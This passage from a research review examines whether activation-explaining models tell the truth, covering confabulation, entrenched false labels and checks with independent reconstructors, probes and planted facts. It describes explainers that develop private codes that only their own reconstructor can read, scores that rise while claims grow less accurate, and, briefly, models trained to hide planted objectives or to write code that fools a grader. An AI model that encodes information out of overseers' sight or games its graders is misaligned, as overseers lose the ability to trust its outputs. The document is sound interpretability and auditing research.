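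In the third version, Claude worked out which features mattered and then wrote related false statements. When the text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude mostly followed the instruction to write only falsehoods, but it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

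To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score how true each claim was of its text. They call the true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model computes.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's own explanations, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
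| Variance explained from the explainer's text, after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two explainers' final scores are almost the same, although one's claims were plausible about a tenth as often as the other's. Judging by variance explained alone, a builder would have little reason to prefer the normal start.

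The normal run is also a clear case of entrenchment. Its share of implausible claims rose from 79% to 92% while the loop's own score improved. Joint training made the false-start explainer slightly more truthful, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible.

Training therefore removed content that didn't help reconstruction, whether true or false, and kept false content that did. The sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it carried no information about any of them. A false statement about Portuguese fishing villages still carries information if the explainer tends to write such statements about texts on folk crafts.

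#### How false text can rebuild an activation

The researchers suggest two causes. The first is that a few true details may be enough to rebuild the activation. Even the false explanations usually quoted the last word correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes that word, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's explanations, it explained 67% of the variance after 540 steps. If so, the rest of the explanation hardly affects the score, and training does little to make it accurate.

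The other possible cause is that the false claims vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn. They might preserve the text's general theme or contain subtler patterns. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on lists of numbers written by another model picks up that model's preference for an animal. Both causes could be at work, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

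In a quick follow-up, the explainer began by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It was bad at this after the warm start, explaining 0.19 of the variance, compared with 0.35 for a normal start. After joint training it reached 0.67. Its output loosely imitated the source texts, often with the right theme or tone but the wrong details. Very different kinds of text can therefore get nearly the same score.

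#### Limits of the experiment

The falsehood may have persisted partly because of the drift penalty. The researchers presumably kept the penalty, since they changed little else in the training code, and it would have discouraged the false-start explainer from becoming more truthful. Runs with weaker penalties could show how large this effect was, though too weak a penalty might let the text become unreadable.

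Qwen2.5-7B is also small and fairly old, and the training set was a fifth of the usual size. Even the normal run was much less accurate than Anthropic's explainer for Claude Opus 4.6, although that explainer's variance explained was lower, at 0.61. Larger models might recover better from a bad start.

The results also depend on a single AI judge. It was told to give partial credit generously, so harsh grading is unlikely to explain the low percentages. A claim that is false about the text could also be true about the model, if the model misread the text. This probably explains few of the false claims, and certainly not most of the ones that Claude invented.

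### Better reconstruction with more unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They had a judge model compare each claim with the source text and label it supported, contradicted or unsupported. They also counted writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. The standard Qwen run got worse, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat.

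They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into an index. The index rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. On all three models, the loop's score improved while the quality of its claims got worse. These correlations aren't evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

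The four open-model explainers that Anthropic released had similar problems, with 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that saw only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the text picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. The explanations also became better at distinguishing closely related texts during the reruns. An explainer can therefore become more informative and less accurate at the same time.

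In one Qwen example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation is right that the text is revealing someone's real name, but the three names it gives, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. The last two resemble "Grizzell". A wrong name that sounds like the right one may help the reconstructor more than the true but vague phrase "a person's name".

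The two studies judged claims differently, which may explain some of their disagreement about whether the rate rises. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it. A correct report that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" could fail this test if the word hasn't appeared yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked only at claims they could check against the text. They also used different, probably much larger, target models. Neither study found that ordinary joint training reduces false claims.

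### Testing with an independent reconstructor

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstructor uses. He took 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen explainer's output and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. He counted a claim as grounded if the reconstruction got noticeably worse, and only about 2% met that test. Paraphrasing the explanation did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that the reconstruction depends on the explanation's general subject.

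The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The figure may also be low partly because many of the details weren't in the activations. Simple classifiers trained to read the activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject. But training an explainer to reconstruct activations does little to stop it from including details it can't recover from them.

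#### Private codes

Dingeto then built small artificial settings in which each text came from a fixed template with a few slots to fill, so he knew exactly what every activation could contain. In all five standard training runs, the explainer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. For example, if an explainer wrote "mirror" for every story about a key, its reconstructor could learn that "mirror" means a key.

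He exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the explainer's output. The share of claims in the coded slots that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at interpreting descriptions. A reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same results.

After every round, a builder could train a second reconstructor on descriptions from another source and compare its score with the original's. In Dingeto's standard runs, the original reconstructor scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A growing gap would suggest that the explainer is increasingly encoding information in ways that only its own reconstructor can decode.

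The test detects conventions that the explainer and its reconstructor developed together, but it can miss inherited errors, because two reconstructors trained on the same false descriptions could both rebuild activations from them. In the Qwen experiment, a second reconstructor trained on Claude's false explanations would probably rebuild activations quite well from the false-start explainer's output. The independent reconstructor therefore needs to be trained on descriptions that someone has checked, or at least on descriptions with different mistakes.

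The second reconstructor is also a test, and using it as the training reward would weaken it, because an explainer trained against it for long enough could learn its quirks too. Dingeto found something similar when he rewarded the explainer directly for grounded claims. The reward rose because the explainer combined and rearranged its sentences, but a separate check showed no improvement.

#### Changing the target model

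Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, trains the target model so that small added predictors can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial settings, new explainers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

RECAP worked only partly on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. About 44% of the words the explainer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate classifier that read the activation was more reliable than the explanations. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

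Dingeto also tested the classifier on true explanations edited to include a false word, choosing the word that lowered the reconstruction score least. These edits removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. The classifier still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, whereas without RECAP it was at chance.

RECAP can't help explain a finished model, because it requires training that model further, which changes what is being explained. It covers only facts that the builder chose in advance, and it ensures only that the activation contains those facts, which the model may never use.

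### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues kept the target model fixed and changed the reward. They argue that ordinary reconstruction can leave some true and useful information unrewarded.

Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down, each with equal probability, and the reconstructor must also output a direction of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of the directions that an explanation leaves possible, the smallest expected squared error is

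$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

With no information, $\mu$ is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the explanation gets no reward. The explanation "right or up" is equally informative, since it also rules out two directions, but it gets a reward because it reduces the error to about 0.59.

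Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy could have come from an activation pointing either right or up. The explanation "horizontal" now rules out up, which lowers the error. Flow-NLA adds up these errors over many noise levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise, and rewards explanations that make the total small.

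| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for answering questions about the text, and contained fewer false or unsupported claims and fewer writing defects. They were a little worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a request, and a little better for Gemma.

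Most of the improvement comes from keeping the explanations from getting worse. Late in training, the share of unsupported claims was near or below its level after the warm start, whereas it had usually risen under the standard method. Most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward also favors any wording that helps predict the activation, even if it is false. Their theory explains why the reward captures more information, but not why the explanations became more truthful. They also did not rerun the false start, which would show whether Flow-NLA can correct bad seed explanations or only slows their decline.

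### Checking a rebuilt text against the original

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) replaces the reconstructor with questions about the source text. The explainer reads an activation and writes its best guess at the text that produced it. A separate, frozen language model then answers the questions using only this guess. A judge compares the answers with the original text, so the explainer and its reader can't develop a private code in the same way.

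The reward combines three scores: 35% for questions about the overall meaning, 35% for questions about details, and 30% for matching the names and numbers in the original. In each round, the explainer writes eight guesses per activation and trains to prefer a high-scoring one over a low-scoring one, as SAEExplainer does. With a small Qwen model reading Llama 8B activations, the average score on the questions rose from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four. The best competing method scored 0.492. (Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with a natural language autoencoder.)

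When Llama explained its own activations, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4% over four rounds. Qwen3-32B answered and graded the questions in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it answers and grades.

A test on short clinical summaries shows more clearly what the training changed. It used the explainer trained on Llama's own activations, and a different judge scored the parts that needed one.

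| | Before preference training | After four rounds | With no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the patient's main complaint | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Correct sex | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Age correct within two years | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Invented patient name | 6% | 10% | 0% |

The explainer got better at reporting the main complaint, but its measured accuracy on the patient's sex fell to the level of guessing, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing on age. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward rarely included questions about such attributes. Even a reward based on true answers can therefore let an explainer get worse at reporting facts that the questions don't cover, while its average score rises.

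The explainer invented a patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for competing methods. Its rate was even lower, at 6%, before preference training. The low rate therefore probably comes from learning to rebuild the text, or from omitting names, since the explainer gave the correct name only 3% of the time.

This method relies on the source text, which is evidence from outside the loop, so it is well suited to catching invented names and numbers. It is less suited to finding something the model knows or plans but the text doesn't mention, such as the planted objective in the Haiku audit. An explainer that correctly reported such a thing would get no points for it, and could lose some if the report replaced words from the text.

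## Checking explanations against evidence from outside the loop

As Zhao and colleagues' results show, outside evidence helps only with the mistakes it can contradict.

### The test for an anchor

A builder can test a possible anchor by supposing that the explainer and its scorer share a particular mistake, such as labeling the "shall" feature "legal text", and asking whether the new evidence would contradict it.

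Suppose a loop accepts 1,000 labels, and 100 of them are wrong because of a shared mistake (these numbers are made up). The builder tries two checks. One edits texts and reruns the target model on them, and the other uses a judge model trained on the same seed labels as the explainer.

| | Edit and rerun | Judge trained on the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels it contradicts | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
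| Right labels it contradicts | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Agreement with the loop | 87.5% | 95% |
| Wrong labels among those that pass | 2.3% | 10% |

The judge agrees with the loop more often, but its verdicts don't help identify labels affected by the shared mistake. It rejects wrong labels at the same rate as right ones, so the labels that pass are no more accurate on average than the full set.

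### Changing the text and rerunning the target model

Changing every "shall" in a lease to "must" tests whether the feature depends on the word or on the kind of document. Computing the activation-based scores described earlier also requires running the target model, but mostly on texts chosen to match a label. An edit, however, can remove something the label doesn't mention.

One edit rarely settles a label, since the lease alone can't show whether a label is too narrow.

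Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for whole behaviors instead of single features. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behavior and write a yes/no question that detects it in a single response. The question then stays fixed.
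3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, collect 30 new responses and have a separate model answer the fixed question for each one.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and drop the weak cases.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the names `max` and `min` had caused it.

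Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behavior occurs. They count the claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and discard anything in between. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought them worth testing. A model that isn't shown the result writes the description of each edit, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

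The gap between 15 and 50 points is there because of sampling noise. For a behavior that occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points. The training data uses samples of 10, which raises the standard error to about 22 points, so more of those labels will be wrong. But these errors are mostly random, and training can average them out.

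Language models still choose the experiments and classify the responses, but the investigator's opinion doesn't decide whether a claim is true. An investigator that wrongly suspects the surrounding code will run the experiment and see the error persist. But if it never thinks of the parameter names, the data won't show that they are the cause. Some causes are also hard to test with edits, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being evaluated.

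An investigation costs about $1.90 for evaluation data and $0.90 for training data, not counting running the target model. The first figure is nearly 10,000 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing one feature label. Checking a single label with a few edits would cost far less, since it takes only a few runs of the target model.

#### Interpretability tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders with Neuronpedia labels. A predictor model read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs, it could also query one of the tools up to five times. The table shows how often the predictor ranked a true claim about Gemma above a false one, where 50% is chance.

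| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Neither more tool calls nor a night of automated prompt tuning helped.

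The tools did change the predictors' answers, some for the better and some for the worse. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function. Replacing that default stopped the behavior, so Gemma had copied the name from there. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor had leaned toward the right answer without the tool, but with these descriptions it concluded that the default didn't matter.

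The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations contained, but they almost never linked a cause to a behavior. Among claims where the edit changed the behavior, a judge found an explicit causal statement in 0.6% of cases. An explanation can therefore accurately describe an activation and still lead a reader to the wrong cause.

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues write that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also give reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviors were simple mistakes or odd choices, while Anthropic uses the tools on more sophisticated behavior, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. And Anthropic often wants to know what a model represented, which is a different question from what an edit would change.

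#### Training on measured outcomes

The same investigations can be used to train a model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In one, the model learned to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change its behavior, with the measured outcome as the label. In the other, it learned to write the investigator's full explanation.

Training on outcomes improved both target models in every setting. On new investigations, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. The training also carried over to a task it didn't include, in which users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgment. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterward, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.

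Training on written explanations helped the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, recognize when a hint had influenced its answer (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but it didn't help Qwen3-8B. In another test, other models used the explanations to try to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

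The most likely reason for the difference is label quality. Outcomes are measured, whereas explanations are the investigator's interpretations, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these to be partly wrong. A model that imitates the explanations also learns to sound as certain as an investigator who has run a dozen experiments, even though it has run none. But the two kinds of training were also tested differently, and yes/no answers are easier to learn and to grade, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

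Another result from Karvonen and colleagues shows why the test for an anchor matters. They checked whether the written explanations named the cause the investigator had found, using only cases with a single clear cause. Every model trained on explanations improved on this measure. They treat the result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the answers used for scoring. If the investigator tends to blame the wrong kind of cause, a model that learns to do the same will score higher.

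#### A model that investigated itself

In most of these experiments, a stronger model investigated a weaker one, so the weaker model might simply have learned from the stronger one's judgment. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and trained it on about 40,000 of the resulting claims. It then did about as well as Opus on new claims from Opus's investigations.

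In this loop, the model selects which causes to test, but the results come from measurement. The loop can't entrench a mistake about a cause that the model tests, because the measured outcome will contradict it. It could still entrench a tendency never to test certain causes. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the range of causes tested would narrow over time. The labels could also go out of date between rounds, as some of Guo and colleagues' labels did during training.

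Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, and then both on identical data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

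For anyone choosing an anchor, this means a model's account of its own behavior doesn't deserve extra trust just because the model gave it. It also suggests that a checker from another model family may lose little accuracy on questions about behavior, though the experiment didn't cover feature vectors.

### Planting facts in advance

Researchers can also check explanations against a property they planted in the target model, like the hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5. They call such a model a model organism. Because they chose the property, they know the right answer even if every explainer and scorer gets it wrong.

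*Activation Oracles* tested its oracles on target models that had learned several planted secrets, none of which appeared in the models' prompts. The oracles had been trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a set of activations.

In one test, the target gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the target's internals. In a second test, the target followed a hidden instruction written in code, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers wrote two prompts for each test and used the one that did better on separate validation examples.

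A third test planted facts about 100 invented people, such as a favorite food or board game. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained versions, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores may be partly due to the planting, because the open target models' activations may not have represented the facts reliably. Those models answered over 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions.

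With artificial systems, researchers can know even more of the right answers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) gave language models functions with known definitions to describe, and found that the descriptions usually captured a function's overall behavior but missed local details. The explanation "legal text" is a similar kind of mistake. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so a researcher knows what each part computes. However, an explainer trained on ordinary language models may do badly on such a network simply because the network is unfamiliar.

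#### Planted facts may be too easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can read the subject from this bias. An explainer can then succeed by reporting whatever looks out of place. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why tools that did well on planted secrets failed on natural behavior. The cause of a natural behavior is often an ordinary part of the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so nothing looks out of place.

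Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a behavior matters. They planted three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. They also had each of these models teach the behavior to a new model through its ordinary responses.

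| How the model got the behavior | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Average over the directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Mixed into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Average over models taught by another model | 16.3% |

The same tool can therefore look good or nearly useless depending on how the researcher planted the behavior. Mixing the model's original preference data with the planted behavior is closer to how real models acquire habits, and it gave the lowest figure in the table. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

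The usual precaution is to add unrelated training data, as *Activation Oracles* did with ordinary chats. Szablewski and colleagues found this unreliable. In eight comparisons, they added as much unrelated data as planted data. The behavior became substantially harder for oracles to find in two cases, became easier to find in two, and stayed about the same in four.

Planting a behavior can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that each show a planted behavior 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself. An explainer's score on the damaged model may be a poor predictor of its score on an undamaged one.

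Planted facts are therefore better for exposing failures than for estimating accuracy. To check for the "legal text" mistake, a builder could train the target model to answer in verse whenever a prompt contains "shall" and to answer normally on legal prompts without it. An explainer that attributes the verse to legal text would be wrong, because the builder made "shall" the trigger. Passing would show only that the explainer can avoid the mistake in one case, so the builder should repeat the test with several planting methods.

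### Right answers that don't come from the activation

An explainer can also pass a test without reading the tested property from the activation. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the text that produced them, so an explainer might recover that text and infer the answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. The explainer is also a language model, so it may instead answer from its own knowledge.

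*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained explainer with the same language model given the original text and no activations. On a standard set of factual questions, both averaged 64% for Llama. For Ministral, the text-only version did better, scoring 68% against the explainer's 61%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that an explainer has found anything beyond the text.

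They then taught a target model three versions of a set of facts about invented people. In the original version, a person's name was a clue to the facts, as when a name suggests a country. The second version shuffled the facts between people, and the third used invented names and invented answers. The explainer never trained on these facts.

| Fact about the person | Original | Shuffled | Invented |
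|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Favorite food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Favorite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favorite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The explainer did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. When it read the model that had learned shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, which means it was reporting its own associations.

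Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching invented facts to the explainer but not to the target. The target's activations couldn't contain the facts, yet the explainer answered 12% to 45% of questions about them correctly. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, but probably not all.

A scorer that only checks explanations against the right answer rewards an explainer equally for reading that answer and for guessing it, so training can reinforce guessing.

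The oracles' later results on shuffled facts, 14% and 35%, are better than those in the table, so newer explainers seem to read some information that isn't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a set of tests meant to measure this more carefully. One test uses activations from identical words that followed different earlier text. For example, "She picked it up and left" could follow a story about a suitcase or a gun. An explainer that gives the same description both times is only reading the words. In other tests, the explainer has to predict whether the model is about to change its mind, or what answer it would give if someone interrupted its reasoning.

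Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, mainly by using better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a record of the target model's reasoning and write questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The oracle then had to answer them from the earlier part's activations. The improved oracle still frequently invented details, though fewer than before.

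They also trained a version that received the text instead of the activations, and it seemed to do about as well. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. Still, any test of an explainer should include a text-only version, as CHIVE's did.

The comparison should also include simply asking the target model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues) points out that a tool's apparent success may come from information that prompting alone would have revealed. *AuditBench* tested tools on 56 models trained not to confess their planted behaviors, and the most effective tools overall wrote varied prompts for the target model.

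### Readers that learned from something else

#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in an activation. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A probe has no vocabulary and no knowledge of the world, so it can't fill a gap with a plausible guess. It can learn a mistake only from its examples. If every example with "shall" comes from a contract, the probe may detect contracts, so the examples need contracts without "shall" and conversations with it.

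Probes are especially good at revealing what an explainer leaves out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied oracles that often failed to name a target model's secret word. They trained a probe on the oracles' internal states to identify which of five words was the secret. The probe did far better than the 20% expected from guessing, even when the oracles didn't give the word. The information had reached the oracles but they failed to turn it into an answer, although their answers alone would have suggested that the word wasn't there.

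A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva found that probes identified the secret word almost perfectly from the target models' activations, even when the prompt was unrelated to the word. But each model had only one secret word, and the same models supplied both training and test examples, so the probe may have identified the model instead of the word. Testing on models that supplied no training examples would show which it had identified.

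Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the target model uses it. Each probe also tests for only one thing, which someone has to think of first. Where a probe exists, its accuracy is a useful standard for judging an oracle. Bauer and colleagues could train oracles to match probes on narrow tasks but never to beat them by a significant margin. An oracle that falls well short of a probe is missing information that was available.

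#### Judges from another model family

Open-ended explanations are too varied for probes to check, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. If the judge is the same model as the explainer, or a closely related one, it may favor text that resembles its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that language models tended to overrate their own output, and that this bias grew as the models repeatedly revised the output using their own feedback. Accurate feedback from outside reduced the bias.

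*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but they also tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. The wrong answers matter most for entrenchment, because a judge that would have made the explainer's mistake is likely to approve it.

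Using a judge from another model family is an easy way to reduce this bias. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tool test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, partly because Claude models had both produced the data and made the original predictions. The conclusion didn't change, so bias within one model family doesn't explain it.

A judge from another model family may have the same misconceptions, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If it sees only a few contracts, it will probably accept the explanation "legal text", whichever company built it. It could do better if it saw the results of the rerun on the edited lease, but then the outside evidence would come from the rerun, and the judge would only be reading it.

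Judging explanations is also hard in general. Bauer and colleagues found it difficult to get a model to tell good oracle answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. When they used a judge's score as a training reward, some test results improved and others got worse. Karvonen and colleagues had trouble judging explanations because they often came close to the right cause without quite naming it, and long explanations with many guesses could score well if one of the guesses was right.

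### Labels from people

People didn't learn to write labels from Neuronpedia or GPT-4o-mini, so they are less likely than a model to share an explainer's habits. But they can still make the same mistakes as the explainer if they see only the same strongly activating passages. A human check qualifies as an anchor only if people also see weak activations and near misses. The test by He and colleagues comes closer to this, because readers had to choose between two texts with similar meanings.

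People also disagree with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. When neither expert called it a tie, they agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Judging an explanation of a feature may well be harder, because readers have to infer a pattern from examples.

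Simple agreement can be misleading when most labels look right. Suppose two people check the same labels, each approves 90% of them, and they agree on 84%. If each approved labels at random at that rate, they would still agree on 82% (both approve 81% of the time, and both reject 1%). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people agree on most labels but hardly at all on which ones are wrong, so their verdicts would be little use for finding mistakes.

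When readers disagree, the cause is often a vague question. If they are asked "Is this a good label?", they can apply different standards for how broad a label can be. The builder can instead ask "Will the feature activate on this sentence?" and check the answers by running the target model, which measures each reader's accuracy as well as their agreement.

Human labels can also be less accurate than the model they are used to check. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave a consistently wrong answer on a standard set of exam questions, and that when it seemed to, the official answer often appeared to be wrong. As explainers improve, a larger share of their disagreements with people will come from human error, so the builder should have someone review the disagreements before counting them against the explainer.

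Human time is usually the most expensive part. If two people spend three minutes each on a feature, 500 features take 50 hours. It makes sense to spend those hours on families of features where cheaper anchors contradict the loop, plus a random sample of the rest, since people may notice a mistake that nobody designed a test for. (How many features such a sample needs is a question for the audit.)

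### Which anchors expose which mistakes

The anchors have different weaknesses, so a builder will usually need at least two. The table describes checks that are reasonably well designed.

| Mistake | Edit and rerun | Planted facts | Linear probe | Judge from another family | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label too broad ("legal text" for "shall") | Yes, using legal text without "shall" | Yes, if the planted cause is a single word | Yes, if its examples separate the word from the subject | Often not | Yes, if they see near misses |
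| Label too narrow ("shall" only in leases) | Yes, using other kinds of text | Yes, if the planted cause works in many contexts | Partly, using varied examples | Only if it sees varied passages | Only if they see varied passages |
| Invented name or number | Partly, since the detail may not affect behavior | Yes, for the planted facts | Only for details that have a probe | Yes, if it sees the source text | Yes, if they see the source text |
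| Answer from the explainer's own knowledge | Yes, if the edit should change the answer | Yes, if the facts are arbitrary | Yes, if the activation doesn't contain the answer | Rarely | Rarely |
| Important fact left out | Only if someone tests for it | Yes, for the planted facts | Yes, if someone builds the probe | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Main cost | Runs of the target model, or $1 to $2 for a full investigation | Training a model for each planted fact | Labeled examples | A model call for each explanation | Several minutes for each feature |

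## Auditing successive rounds for errors that persist

An anchor can expose a wrong label, but a builder has to check the same features over successive rounds to see whether training is correcting the mistake or entrenching it.

### Sorting features by what changed

An audit could work like this:

1. Before the first round, group the features into families with similar vectors and draw a gold set at random from each family. Have people settle the correct label for each feature, using near misses and edited texts as well as strong activations.
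2. Keep these features out of every training set, including those of the scorer and any judge model.
3. After each round, have the new explainer label the whole gold set again. Reviewers mark each label right or wrong without knowing which round it came from.
4. Compare the new labels with the earlier ones and sort the features into the groups below.

| Feature | Earlier label | New label | Group |
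|---|---|---|---|
| The word "shall" | Legal text | The word "shall" | Repaired |
| The word "hereby" | Legal text | Contract clauses | Still wrong in the same way |
| Names of rivers | Cooking instructions | Mountains | Wrong in a new way |
| The word "thereof" | The word "thereof" | Legal text | Newly broken |

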